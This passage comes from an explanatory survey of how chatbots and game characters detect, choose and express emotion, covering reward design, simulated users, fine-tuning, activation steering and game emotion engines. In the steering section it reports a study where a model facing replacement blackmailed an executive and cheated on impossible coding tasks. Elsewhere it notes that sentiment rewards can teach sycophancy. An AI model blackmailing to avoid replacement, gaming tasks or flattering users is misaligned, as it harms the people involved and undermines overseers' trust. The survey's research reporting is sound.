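A weight of 1 already picks the wrong reply, even though it sounds like an even balance between the two aims. The tipping point also depends on how the designer counts the scores. If the system collects the sentiment score at every turn but the success score only once, and the conversation runs for three turns at the same sentiment, A scores 1 − 1.5λ and B scores 2.4λ. The preference then flips at about 0.26. A designer who sets λ on single replies and then trains on whole conversations can therefore end up with a system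 that prefers the wrong reply, even though λ hasn't changed.

Shi and Yu's formula has the same weakness in principle. A turn that the detector rates as certainly positive earns 10 points, so two such turns earn as much as finding the bus. This was harmless in their system because callers were almost never pleased, but a companion app with the same reward would have many happy users.

### LUSTER

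In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in LUSTER, a working assistant that looks up and books restaurants, hotels, trains and similar services. A fairly small language model, with three billion parameters (adjustable numbers), does every step and writes each intermediate result as text that a developer can read.

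For each message, the model first picks one of seven labels for the user: neutral, fearful, dissatisfied, apologetic, abusive, excited or satisfied. It then identifies what the user wants, such as a hotel or a train, and records the details it has so far, such as the date and price. After a database search, it decides what to convey, picks a stance (neutral, compassionate, apologetic, enthusiastic or appreciative) and writes the reply. With the lost booking, it might record "dissatisfied", find another hotel, choose "apologetic" and write the offer. Because none of the stances is firm, the model can respond to a user it labels "abusive" with compassion or an apology, but it has no stance for setting a limit.

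The system first learned to imitate 8,438 written dialogues between people, labelled with the emotions of both speakers. It then trained by reinforcement learning with a simulated user that answers each reply and shows an emotion of its own. The reward consisted of two signals.

One is about the next turn. The system drafts several replies to the same message, the simulated user reacts to each, and each reaction counts as +1, 0 or −1. The reward is then

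(reaction − average reaction) / standard deviation

so a reply earns credit only for doing better than the alternatives. Suppose there are six drafts, of which one pleases the user, one annoys the user and four leave the user neutral. The average is 0 and the standard deviation about 0.58, so the pleasing reply earns about +1.7 and the annoying one −1.7. If all six get the same reaction, the system discards them, because they carry no information about which reply is better. This comparison matters with a furious customer, who may react badly to everything.

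The other signal is about the whole conversation. A completed task is worth 80 points, a failed one −40, and each turn along the way −1. A separate program learns from these totals to estimate how much each action improves the prospects of success. The combined reward is 0.1 times that estimate plus the emotion reward. (The weight is on the task here, and the two parts have different scales, so 0.1 does not make success a minor concern.)

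Feng and colleagues trained versions with and without each part and ran 3,000 simulated conversations with each. Sentiment is the simulated user's average score on the scale from −1 to 1. The last column shows how often replies left out or invented facts.

| Version | Tasks completed | User sentiment | Factual slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only, no emotion labels | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
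| Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Emotion labels, sentiment reward only | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Emotion labels, success reward only | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Emotion labels, both rewards (LUSTER) | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

The version trained on sentiment alone got the most positive sentiment from simulated users but completed the fewest tasks, much like reply B in the hotel lobby example. It also made the most factual errors, which simulated users don't necessarily notice. When trained with both rewards, LUSTER completed more tasks than any other version and kept part of the gain in sentiment.

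This trade-off doesn't hold for every model. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with another small model, training on sentiment alone raised task completion from 47.5% to 49.8%. The version trained on both sentiment and success again completed the most tasks, but its users were slightly less happy than those of the version trained only on success. Developers therefore have to find the right balance for each model.

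As a simpler alternative, Feng and colleagues added instructions to GPT-4o-mini's prompt to consider the user's emotions and answer appropriately. Task completion went from 32.3% to 32.0%, and sentiment from 0.229 to 0.230. They suggest that the system had few turns in which to adapt because it gave long, exhaustive answers in short conversations. A stronger model might do better with the same instructions.

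Crowd workers then received a goal, such as finding a train with certain properties, and talked to one of three systems. Afterwards, they said whether the system had found everything they needed and rated how they felt from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). EmoLoop is an earlier system by some of the same researchers. It also used emotion, but they trained only one of its components on emotion.

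| System | Valid ratings | Reported success | Feeling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop | 86 | 82.6% | 3.86 |
| LUSTER without emotion or rewards | 98 | 87.8% | 4.05 |
| LUSTER | 99 | 90.9% | 4.22 |

LUSTER's lead over EmoLoop is statistically significant on both measures. Feng and colleagues report no significant lead over the stripped-down LUSTER, which is the comparison relevant to emotion. The ratings fit the idea that attention to emotion helps people, but they don't isolate its effect, because the full system had both emotion labels and practice at completing tasks, and the stripped-down version had neither.

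In the transcripts, LUSTER asked clarifying questions in 72.7% of conversations, against 53.1% for the stripped-down version, and closed warmly in 22.2%, against 10.2%. It apologized only slightly more often, in 22.0% against 18.9%. As in the bus system, much of its response to users' feelings was to work more carefully on the task.

Some replies misfired. One user wrote "ok cool thanks!" after getting everything they needed, and LUSTER asked what day they would like to travel. The stripped-down version apologised to a user and, when asked why, said it was programmed to apologise even without a reason. Real users also wrote much shorter requests than the simulated ones, sometimes just "Train." A policy trained on talkative simulated users gets little practice with such short requests.

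### Simulated users whose mood moves

LUSTER's simulated user shows one of a few emotions at each turn. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed simulated user, built to test how well chatbots support people. A language model plays a character with a personality, a backstory, a reason for talking and a wish it must not reveal. The character also has an emotion score from 0 to 100.

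After each reply from the chatbot, the model answers a fixed series of questions about what the chatbot was trying to express, whether that fits the person's purpose and hidden wish, and what the person would think and feel about it. It then raises or lowers the score by up to 10 points and writes the person's next message in a matching mood. The person says thank you and leaves if the score reaches 100, or gives up and leaves if it falls below 10. The final score is the chatbot's grade.

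In one example, a simulated collector starts at 40 and says that although he goes to lots of events, something is missing. Four chatbots answered the same opening:

| Chatbot | Reply | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | A short reflection on feeling hollow amid the bustle, and a question | 50 |
| o3 | A list of four possible "gaps", with exercises | 45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Advice to notice moments that make his eyes light up | 35 |
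| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A long comparison with missing links in its own knowledge | 30 |

All four replies are friendly, and a sentiment score for the replies would hardly separate them. The movement in the user's score does.

To test whether the simulated user's mood changes as a real person's would, Zhang and colleagues gave four people the same information as the simulation for 100 moments and asked whether the mood should rise or fall. The four agreed with the simulation 85.3% of the time and with one another 78.5% of the time. This is good evidence for the direction of the changes, but not for their size. Zhang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.82 between the final scores and ratings on a questionnaire that psychologists use for counselling relationships. But a language model filled in the questionnaire based on the simulated user's own thoughts, so the correlation mainly shows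 that the simulation is consistent with itself.

Chatbots' scores also depend on which model plays the simulated user. They averaged 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 in that role and 64.8 with GPT-4o, which Zhang and colleagues noticed gave credit for surface reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" The ranking of the chatbots stayed similar, so the choice matters less for a test, which needs only the ranking. It matters more for training, because a system trained with the more generous simulated user can be rewarded for empty comfort.

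Two people may sound equally upset when one wants advice and the other wants someone to listen. The system in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore picks replies by need instead of by emotion label. It keeps up to three guesses, in plain words, about what the user needs, and updates them by calculating how likely the user's latest message would be if each guess were right. It then drafts four replies and prefers one that resembles strategies that worked in earlier conversations and that would draw different reactions depending on which guess is right. The user's reaction then helps the system tell which need is the real one.

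On Zhang and colleagues' test, this method raised one model's score from 59.2 with a plain prompt to 73.0. When Xu and colleagues simulated the user with Claude Opus 4.6 instead of DeepSeek-V3, the scores fell to 50.2 with the plain prompt and 55.9 with the method. The advantage shrank from 13.8 points to 5.7, so more than half of it depended on which model simulated the user. Human judges who didn't know which system produced which conversation preferred the method's conversations to the plain prompt's 65% of the time on average, but only 45% of the time in one of the four comparisons.

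### Role, relationship and purpose

The right reply depends on who is speaking and their relationship with the user. An apology for a lost booking suits a hotel's chatbot but would be strange from an innkeeper in a fantasy game, who might bark that the room went to someone who paid. Training the game's characters with a reward for the player's positive sentiment would remove that rudeness, along with the villains' menace. "I'd be furious too!" is odd from the hotel that lost the booking but natural from a companion app that the customer has talked to every day for a year. The customer's message is the same in all three cases, so a policy that sees only the user's sentiment can't tell them apart.

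People in the same situation can want different replies. In each of Zhang and colleagues' 100 test conversations, the user has one of eight hidden wishes. In 13 conversations the user wants empathy rather than mere comfort, in 15 they want advice that solves the problem, and in another 13 they hope to reflect on their own behaviour and grow. In 11, the user is convinced they are blameless and wants the chatbot to agree. For those users, the score rises when the chatbot takes their side, whether or not they are right. A system that trains on reactions like these can learn sycophancy, which means pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

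A hotel can check whether its chatbot booked a room, however the customer felt when the chat ended. Because Feng and colleagues counted completed tasks separately, they could see that the sentiment-only version was failing. No such count exists for a user who has quarrelled with a friend. If the chatbot says the friend was entirely to blame, the user may feel happier that evening but lose the friend by the end of the month, and the reward will reflect only how the user felt that evening.

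## How the chosen emotion is put into words and voice

After the policy selects a calm apology for the guest with the lost booking, the system still has to produce it. PARRY picked its angry lines from ready-made lists, which works only if the designer can foresee the conversation. A program that composes its own sentences needs another way to make them sound angry or kind. Developers have found several ways to do this, most of which also change things other than the tone.

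### Replies written to an emotion label

*Emotional Chatting Machine* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that takes as input the user's message and the emotion its reply should carry (angry, disgust, happy, like, sad or other). An ordinary program answered "Worst day ever. I arrived late because of the traffic" with "You were late." The Emotional Chatting Machine answered "It's depressing" when the chosen emotion was sad, and "Keep smiling! Things will get better" when it was happy.

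The program turns the emotion label into a list of numbers that influences every choice of word. It also has an internal emotional state that fades as the sentence goes on, because applying the emotion equally strongly throughout can make the sentence ungrammatical. After each word, the program multiplies the state by fractions between 0 and 1, and training penalises any of the state left at the end. If every fraction were 0.7, about 3% of the state would remain after ten words.

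The last part separates emotional words, such as "lovely", from ordinary ones, such as "person". At each step the program calculates a probability α of using an emotional word, and then

probability of a given emotional word = α × its share among emotional words

If α is 0.3 and "lovely" has a 20% share, its probability is 6%.

Zhou and colleagues had no large collection of conversations with emotion labels, so they trained a classifier, which was right only 62% of the time, and used it to label about 4.4 million replies. When they tested the finished program with the same classifier, it detected the requested emotion in 77% of replies, against 18% for an ordinary program that ignored the label. Three human raters found the emotion in only 42%, against 15%. The human figures are the better guide, because a program trained on the classifier's labels can learn its mistakes, and the classifier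 will then count those mistakes as correct.

The raters recognised happiness in 70% of the replies meant to be happy, but anger in only 22% of those meant to be angry. Zhou and colleagues attribute the low figure for anger to a shortage of angry examples. They had the program reply to every message in every emotion, so the study tested whether it could produce an emotion on demand, not whether that emotion would suit the user.

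### Learning from people who listened

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, collected examples of people responding well instead of specifying a target emotion. They hired 810 workers in the United States. For each conversation, one worker chose an emotion word from a set of 32, such as "proud" or "lonely", and described a time they had felt that way. They discussed it with a partner who saw neither the word nor the description and had to infer the feeling from the conversation. The resulting collection, EmpatheticDialogues, has 24,850 short conversations.

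The researchers took a model that had learned to reply from 1.7 billion Reddit conversations and trained it further on the new conversations. The original training had taken two days on 32 chips, and the extra training took an hour on one. Raters then scored single replies from 1 to 5.

| Reply written by | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Reddit only | 2.31 | 2.21 | 3.89 |
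| Same model after the extra training | 3.25 | 3.33 | 4.30 |
| Human listener | 4.19 | 4.55 | 4.68 |

Rashkin and colleagues also tested programs that pick a stored reply instead of writing one. Replacing the stored Reddit comments with the listeners' replies raised one program's empathy score from 2.82 to 3.45 with no further training. Much of the problem was therefore the Reddit comments, which seldom read like an attentive listener's replies.

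Adding an emotion label did less. The researchers put a classifier's guess at the emotion in front of each message, as in "proud I finally got promoted!" This didn't help the model that wrote its own replies, which scored 3.16 with the label and 3.25 without it. It seemed to help a larger program that picked replies (3.93 with the label, 3.71 without), but labeling the message's topic instead helped that program slightly more (4.03). Each score has a margin of error of about 0.1, so there is little sign that the label's emotional content mattered.

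### An instruction before the reply

Current language models can write in many tones on request, so the cheapest method is to add a line to the prompt. The software estimates the user's emotion, inserts a sentence about it, and has the model continue from there. Belkhir and Sadat (2023), in *Beyond Information*, compared three versions of ChatGPT on conversations from EmpatheticDialogues:

- the ordinary chatbot
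- a version with an external classifier, which labelled the user's emotion and inserted "Looks like you're feeling [emotion]" as if the chatbot had written it
- a version with prompting alone, which added "Try to understand how I'm feeling" as if the user had written it

One user complains that the internet connection keeps dropping. The ordinary chatbot lists technical fixes. The classifier version expresses sympathy and asks whether the user has contacted the provider. The prompt-only version says it can imagine how frustrating this must be but offers no help.

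Overall, the classifier version expressed positive emotions more often than the ordinary chatbot. It expressed less disgust, disappointment and anger, but more sadness and remorse. The prompt-only version expressed more negative emotions and fewer positive ones than the ordinary chatbot. Even with neutral users, it expressed more anger and sadness. Belkhir and Sadat think this is because people rarely write "try to understand how I'm feeling" when they are happy, so the sentence suggests distress.

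The same classifier labelled the users' messages and the chatbots' replies, and nobody rated the replies for empathy. The study therefore shows that inserting a sentence changes the mix of emotions in the replies, but not which mix users would prefer. The inserted sentence describes the user's feelings and leaves the tone of the reply to the model, so a designer who wants a particular tone has to specify it, for example "apologise once, calmly, then offer a room."

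### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning builds the tone into the model instead of requesting it each time. The developer collects messages paired with replies in the preferred style. For each example, the training program checks what probability the model gives to every word of the preferred reply, and adjusts the model to raise it. The quantity to reduce is

loss = −(sum of the logarithms of those probabilities)

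During fine-tuning, a word the model gave a 50% chance adds 0.7 to the loss and one at 10% adds 2.3, so the least expected words influence the adjustment most. Developers can also fine-tune with a reward, as in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation* (2024), which aims to match a suitable level of empathy.

Changing every parameter of a large model is expensive. A common shortcut, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on called an adapter. Where the model would multiply its input x by a large table of numbers W, the adapted model calculates

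output = Wx + (scale) × BAx

with A and B as two narrow tables. If W is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers. With a width of 16, A and B together hold 128,000.

Schuchert and Holz trained five such adapters for Aura, the webcam system that changes its explanations according to the user's face. They had a language model rewrite each of 500 neutral answers in five ways: with an analogy, with a concrete example, in a more encouraging tone, as a summary, and in simpler words. The instructions for the encouraging version prohibited any mention of the user's feelings. An adapter trained this way can sound supportive without telling users that they are frustrated, which is a sensible precaution when the system estimates emotion from a face.

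A second language model then graded the adapters on nine abilities, each from 1 to 5. Four adapters averaged 3.88 to 3.95, at least as high as the unmodified model's 3.88. The adapter for simpler words averaged 3.54, and its safety score fell from 4.16 to 3.53, even though its training examples targeted only shorter sentences and easier vocabulary. Training for warmth can have similar side effects, including a loss of accuracy.

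### Changing the model's activations

As a language model processes a sentence, it calculates long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to predict the next word. Activation steering changes these numbers directly while the model writes, without changing the prompt or the parameters.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They recorded its activations on the stories, averaged them for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. The remainder is a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases that distinguishes, say, "calm" from the rest. The researchers also removed patterns that were common in neutral text. To steer the model, they added some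 of a direction to its activations:

new activations = old activations + s × N × v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, N is the usual size of the activations, and s is the strength. When s is 0.05, the change is a twentieth of the activations' usual size.

The model also represents the current speaker's emotion separately from the other party's. Its activations just before a reply begins predict the reply's emotional tone well (r = 0.87, where 1 would be perfect), and better than its activations at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). This resembles the separate steps of estimating the user's state and choosing a tone, although no programmer wrote either step. The emotion directions mostly track what matters for the next few words, and Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting emotional state for the chatbot.

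They then tested how steering affected the model's sycophancy. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggests coincidence and proposes a test with a dated, sealed painting. With "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it calls the paintings "a profound gift of presence and love made visible." With "calm" subtracted, it swears at the user and demands that they see a psychiatrist immediately. A designer who added "loving" to get a kinder tone would also have changed what the chatbot told this user about the paintings.

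The effects are not limited to conversation. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced, and it blackmailed an executive in 22% of trials. Adding "desperate" at a strength of 0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks with impossible requirements, "desperate" also made the model cheat far more often. It sometimes cheated while writing prose that showed no emotion, so checking the tone of the output would have missed the change.

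These results show that emotion directions influence behaviour. Anthropic cautions in its summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), that the results don't show whether a model feels anything.

Steering also works on other models and languages. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports average shifts of roughly 50% in Hindi, the weakest language tested, and over 80% on German theatre texts. It recommends steering only where the process is transparent and the user directs it, as in a tool for adjusting the tone of one's own writing. Steering requires access to the model's internals, which a hotel renting a chatbot from another company generally doesn't have.

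### Speaking in the right tone

A spoken reply carries emotion in its pitch, pace and loudness as well as its words. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that takes recorded speech as input and replies in speech, so it can use the user's tone of voice. It also accepts an optional pair of numbers for the user's emotion, valence and arousal, each from −1 to 1, which the software places in the prompt before the reply. An angry user is at (−0.85, 0.85) and a sad one at (−0.75, −0.65), though the researchers describe these positions as practical choices, not psychological facts.

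Because the scale is continuous, the software can account for uncertainty in readings from a camera or other sensor. It multiplies each emotion's position by its estimated probability and adds the results. If a face seems 60% sad and 40% neutral, the result is (−0.45, −0.39), or mild sadness. The method works less well for mixtures of emotions. A face that seems half angry and half sad lands at (−0.80, 0.10), between "frustrated" and "disgusted". Dindar and colleagues acknowledge that a single point can't represent a blend of emotions.

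The researchers fine-tuned an existing voice model on about 18,000 artificial exchanges. In 6,000 of these, the user asks one of 500 questions in a neutral voice, and each question has twelve different replies, one per emotion, so the model can predict the right reply only by using the two numbers that represent the user's emotion. The replies support the user instead of mirroring the emotion, so anger gets a calm, firm voice, and sadness a warm, gentle one. In a third of the emotional examples, the researchers left out the numbers so that the model would also learn to rely on the user's voice.

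Twenty listeners heard neutral questions, saw the emotion the user was supposed to be feeling, and rated how well seven systems' replies suited it. For a larger comparison, an audio language model scored replies in two settings.

| System | Listeners' rating | Automated score, neutral voice with stated emotion | Automated score, emotional voice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympatheia | 3.86 | 4.37 | 4.74 |
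| Qwen3-Omni | 3.32 | 2.59 | 4.69 |
| Kimi-Audio | 2.95 | 3.64 | 4.03 |
| GLM-4-Voice, the starting model | 2.23 | 1.76 | 3.80 |

Sympatheia's lead is large when the system has to act on a stated emotion, but its lead over Qwen3-Omni almost disappears when the user sounds emotional. The listening test also favoured the kind of reply Sympatheia was trained to give. Dindar and colleagues trained it on generated replies that explicitly acknowledged the user's feelings, and they told listeners to reserve high ratings for replies that did so. Listeners who dislike hearing "I can tell you're upset" from a machine had no way to show it. The automated judge came from the same Qwen family as the models that wrote and voiced the training examples.

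The voice's pitch tended to vary more when the arousal number was higher, with a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.08 for the starting model. Random errors of about 0.1 in each estimated number lowered the automated score from 4.32 to 3.79, and errors of about 0.5 lowered it to 3.30.

### Changing course in the middle of a reply

Sympatheia must have its two numbers before it starts to speak, and they stay fixed until the reply ends. If the user starts to look disappointed halfway through, the system can't respond until the next turn. Aura, which prints text instead of speaking, can respond sooner by switching adapters partway through an answer. The new adapter uses the model's stored record of the conversation so far, so the answer continues without restarting.

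Aura continually estimates the user's state and picks the adapter most likely to re-engage the user. Schuchert and Holz had too few recordings of real users to learn these probabilities, so they learned them from 24,929 sessions written by GPT-4o.

In the 20-person study, participants also rated their understanding of a topic from 1 to 7 before and after each conversation. The researchers calculated the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

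gain = (after − before) / (7 − before)

Aura's average gain was 0.59, against 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.41 for the unmodified model. Participants felt they had learned more from Aura, but they did no better on the follow-up questions (89.3% correct, against 90.4% and 89.8%). Eleven of the 20 ranked Aura first, and none noticed its style changing mid-answer.

Delay limits how useful these changes can be. Aura prints one character every 0.05 seconds and can change style only at the end of a sentence, so a user who frowns at the first words of a 100-character sentence waits about five seconds for a change. By then the user may have worked out the difficulty alone, or be frowning at something else. After each change, Aura can't change style again for at least three seconds.

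Some of the delay comes from the way Aura smooths its readings. When a reading is more than 40% above the current estimate, Aura moves the estimate halfway towards it, and otherwise only a fifth of the way. Suppose the estimate for confusion is 0.2 and the readings jump to 0.8. The estimate reaches 0.5 after one reading and 0.65 after two. If the user then understands and the readings drop back to 0.2, the estimate is still 0.49 after two more. Aura therefore detects confusion faster than it detects that the confusion has passed, and may go on simplifying for someone who no longer needs it.

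Shorter waits would make the system react to more false alarms. A spoken version would face another problem, because listeners might notice a voice changing from brisk to soothing mid-answer more readily than Aura's readers noticed a change of style on screen.

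## How game characters are given feelings that change

A hotel chatbot that detects anger and apologises may store information about the customer, but it has no emotional state of its own to maintain. A game character needs feelings of its own because it has a part in a story and its own reasons for reacting. For example, a smuggler should tense up when a friendly player asks what is in the barrels. A warm reply would match the player's sentiment but spoil the scene.

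The chatbot PARRY had feelings that changed, and it sometimes answered a compliment with anger. But its rules fitted only one character, a paranoid clerk. A role-playing game may have hundreds of characters with different things to lose, so designers look for a general way to calculate how any character would feel about any event.

### Events, actions and objects

Many of these methods are based on appraisal, or judging what an event means for one's goals. The version best known among programmers is the OCC model, named after the initials of the psychologists who published it in 1988. The revised edition of *The Cognitive Structure of Emotions* (Ortony, Clore and Collins, 2022) sorts emotions by what the person is reacting to: an event, someone's responsibility for an event, or an object. People judge events by their goals, actions by their standards and objects by their tastes.

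If a thief takes a farmer's seed corn, the loss threatens the farmer's goal of planting a field, which causes distress. The theft also breaks a rule the farmer believes in, which causes reproach. Distress and reproach together make anger. If a storm had ruined the same corn, the farmer would be distressed but would have nobody to be angry with. The model distinguishes emotions by these judgements instead of by bodily feelings or facial expressions. This suits programmers, because a game can store a character's goals far more easily than it can simulate his bodily responses.

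### GAMYGDALA

Popescu, Broekens and van Someren (2013), in *GAMYGDALA*, turned part of the OCC model into a program that developers can plug into a game, much as they plug in a physics engine. (The name is a pun on the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion.) It spares the designer from writing an emotion by hand for every character and event. The designer gives each character some goals and describes how events affect them, using three numbers:

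- utility, from −1 to 1, is how much the character wants something to happen, with negative values for outcomes it dreads
- event likelihood, from 0 to 1, is how sure the character is that the event is real, so a rumour can count for less than something it saw
- congruence, from −1 to 1, is how far the event makes the outcome more or less likely

The program then calculates

desirability = congruence × utility

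outcome likelihood = (congruence × event likelihood + 1) / 2

intensity = |desirability × change in outcome likelihood|

where the vertical bars mean ignoring a minus sign. In one of the paper's examples, a villager dreads the destruction of the village, with a utility of −0.9. The villager comes to believe, with a likelihood of 0.6, that monsters have surrounded the village. Later the danger passes.

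| | Monsters surround the village | The danger passes |
|---|---|---|
| Event likelihood | 0.6 | 0 |
| Desirability | 1 × −0.9 = −0.9 | 1 × −0.9 = −0.9 |
| Likelihood of destruction | (0.6 + 1) / 2 = 0.8 | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| Change | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| Intensity | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Emotion | Fear | Joy and relief |

The villager has no earlier estimate of the danger, so the whole 0.8 counts as a change. By the time the monsters leave, the fear has decayed from 0.72 to 0.36, so the villager is joyful and relieved but still rather frightened. Other characters can react differently to the same event. A monster that gives the village's destruction a utility of 1 would get a hope of 0.8 from the siege.

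TU Delft's published code, *Gamygdala.js*, gives different results for this example. It starts every outcome at a likelihood of 0.5, so the siege raises it by only 0.3 and the fear is 0.27. When the danger passes, the likelihood returns to 0.5, and the code produces hope instead of relief because the village may still fall. To make the villager joyful, the designer has to add an event that rules out destruction, such as the death of the last monster.

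The code also sets how fast feelings fade. By default, it multiplies each emotion by 0.8 for every second that passes:

intensity after t seconds = starting intensity × 0.8^t

If a game multiplies a character's fear by 0.8 every second, a fear of 0.72 falls to 0.37 after three seconds and 0.08 after ten. That might suit a ghost in *Pac-Man*, one of Popescu and colleagues' example games, but a villager's fear after a siege should last longer. Multiplying by 0.9977 instead would make the fear take about five minutes to halve. In the 2013 design, emotions fade towards a default state that the designer chooses for each character, so a grumpy innkeeper who gets angry calms down only to his usual grumpiness.

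The smuggler's suspicion also fits this scheme. The designer gives him an outcome to avoid, "get caught", and marks questions about the barrels as making it more likely. Even a charming question about them then makes him afraid, and angry at the player for causing the danger. GAMYGDALA doesn't interpret language, so another part of the game has to recognise that the player asked about the barrels. A sentiment score alone would miss this.

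Each character also has a "like" score for the others it knows, which rises when they help its goals and falls when they hinder them. When something happens to another character, the program multiplies the intensity of the emotion by this score. If a neighbour's house burns down, a villager who likes the neighbour feels pity, one who dislikes the neighbour gloats, and one with no opinion feels neither. Because the program leaves out the parts of the OCC model about standards and tastes, the villager with no opinion also wouldn't disapprove if someone had set the fire on purpose.

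The calculated emotions can change what characters do as well as what they say. In a strategy game that Popescu and colleagues built, soldiers run away once their fear passes a threshold. In a shooting game, agitated enemies aim badly and take erratic routes. The calculation is fast enough for large crowds. An ordinary processor handled 5,000 characters, each with five goals and 20 events, in 0.8 seconds.

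Popescu and colleagues did not test whether any of this makes a game more fun. The developers of a JavaScript version made two small experimental games with it. Their paper, *Emotion engines for games in practice*, argues that the technology is ready for industry, and that studios need more exposure to it and easier tools. That may be so, but a studio would also want to know whether players notice the difference.

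### Lasting feelings towards a person or thing

*Emotional Attachments for Story Construction in Virtual Game Worlds* (Eladhari, 2009) sorts feelings by how long they last and whether they have a target. Besides emotions, moods and personality, it includes lasting feelings with a target, such as a fear of spiders. Eladhari calls these sentiments or emotional attachments, and the second name avoids confusion with the sentiment of a message.

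In *World of Minds*, her design for an online game, an attachment usually forms when an emotion reaches 90% of its maximum. If one character greatly amuses another, the amusement soon passes, but the second character may keep an attachment to the first and feel slightly amused whenever the first comes near. The attachment fades very slowly. Personality affects the strength of the reaction, so two characters with the same history can respond differently.

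Eladhari tested the idea on paper with ten players. She ran the game herself, updating the numbers by hand and playing a character called Teresa. The players' own characters acquired attachments in three ways, which the players then rated from 1 to 5.

| How the attachment formed | Example | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Anger towards mittens | 3.33 |
| By the player's choice | Fear of garden gnomes | 4.0 |
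| Through interaction | Interest in Teresa | 4.58 |

One player objected to the anger towards mittens with "What did they ever do to me?" Players tended to invent explanations for the random attachments, but they accepted the attachment to Teresa without discussion. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a person was playing Teresa and could respond to each player. It still supports a sensible rule that designers should let a character's feelings grow out of events the player remembers.

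### Affinity scores

Commercial games often use a simpler system, an affinity score. In the farming game *Stardew Valley*, villagers warm to a player who talks to them and brings presents they like. In *Baldur's Gate 3*, companions approve or disapprove of the player's choices, and their approval affects whether a romance can develop. Designers can check every threshold before release. But a single number can't represent a character who likes the player but doesn't trust them, and enough presents may cancel out a betrayal.

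Chowanda, Blanchfield and colleagues, in *ERiSA*, describe a research system that splits the score in two:

relationship = liking × familiarity

Liking runs from −1 to 1 and follows the character's emotions towards the player. Familiarity runs from 0 to 1 and rises with each meeting. The relationship score is liking multiplied by familiarity, so a character who likes the player a lot (0.8) but hardly knows them (0.1) has a score of 0.08. Once familiarity reaches 0.9, the same liking gives 0.72. The same formula applies to dislike, so a character can't hate a stranger much, whatever the stranger has just done.

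Personality then determines how the character takes each event:

change in emotion = average of events × (extraversion − neuroticism + relationship)

The system has two characters. Cheerful Poppy scores 0.5 for extraversion and −0.1 for neuroticism, and prickly Spike scores 0.2 and 0.5. With a stranger, whose relationship score is 0, the multiplier is 0.6 for Poppy and −0.3 for Spike, so a friendly remark that cheers Poppy up puts Spike in a worse mood. With a friend whose score is 0.65, Spike's multiplier rises to 0.35 and he enjoys the remark too. This is a neat way to make a character suspicious of kindness, but if unpleasant events count as negative numbers, an insult from a stranger improves Spike's mood.

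Sixteen students played both characters at a game in which the first to smile loses. They rated their relationship with the characters at about 1.5 out of 5 after the first session and 2.5 after the second, when the program recognised their faces and used its lines for returning players. Chowanda and colleagues had no comparison character that treated returning players as new, so the ratings might have risen simply because a second conversation feels more familiar.

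### Façade

In *Façade* (2005), the player visits two old friends, Grace and Trip, whose marriage falls apart during the evening. The player types freely, and the characters' attitudes shift in response. *Structuring Content in the Façade Interactive Drama Architecture* (Mateas and Stern, 2005) explains how the program turns a typed sentence into a change of attitude.

Hundreds of hand-written rules reduce each sentence to one or more of about 30 acts, such as praise, criticism, flirtation or agreement. A second set of rules interprets the act in context. For example, agreeing with Trip gets different responses depending on the current conversation (Mateas and Stern, 2005, demonstration paper).

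In the first half of the story, the program uses these acts to update an affinity score, which represents whose side the player is on. The score is zero-sum, so siding more with Grace means siding less with Trip. If the couple are quarrelling about Grace's redecorating and the player praises the room, Trip may take the compliment as an attack. A sentiment score would record only that the player was being nice. The player never sees the affinity score and has to infer it from how the couple behave.

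The program also keeps other counters. Mentioning a sore subject such as sex or divorce draws out more of the couple's history, and pushing too far can reverse their attitudes to the player. In the second half, the program counts how far the player has helped each partner understand their own problems. It also tracks the overall tension of the story, so that the evening builds towards a crisis.

Mateas and Stern had to write about 2,500 short exchanges, most of them in three to five versions for different levels of affinity and tension. Many versions had two to four alternative wordings. One visit lasts about 20 minutes and uses at most a quarter of the material.

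*Façade*'s weak point was understanding what players typed. Mateas and Stern estimated that players got an immediate, meaningful response that fitted the context about 25% of the time, and a partial version of it about 40% of the time. They estimated that the program failed outright to understand players about 30% of the time, according to Grand Text Auto (2008), a blog about games and digital writing. Players may notice fewer failures, because the program deflects and recovers from many of them. The setting also makes failures less obvious, as paranoia did for PARRY, because a couple in the middle of a row can plausibly ignore a guest.

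### A score that a language model updates

A language model can handle sentences that no rule anticipated and judge how a remark should affect the character's attitude. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026, *The Double-Edged Sword of Open-Ended Interaction*) used one prompt to do both in *Campus Culture Week*, a game they built to compare language-model characters with scripted ones. The player is a new student who needs a partner to organise a festival. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes the lines.

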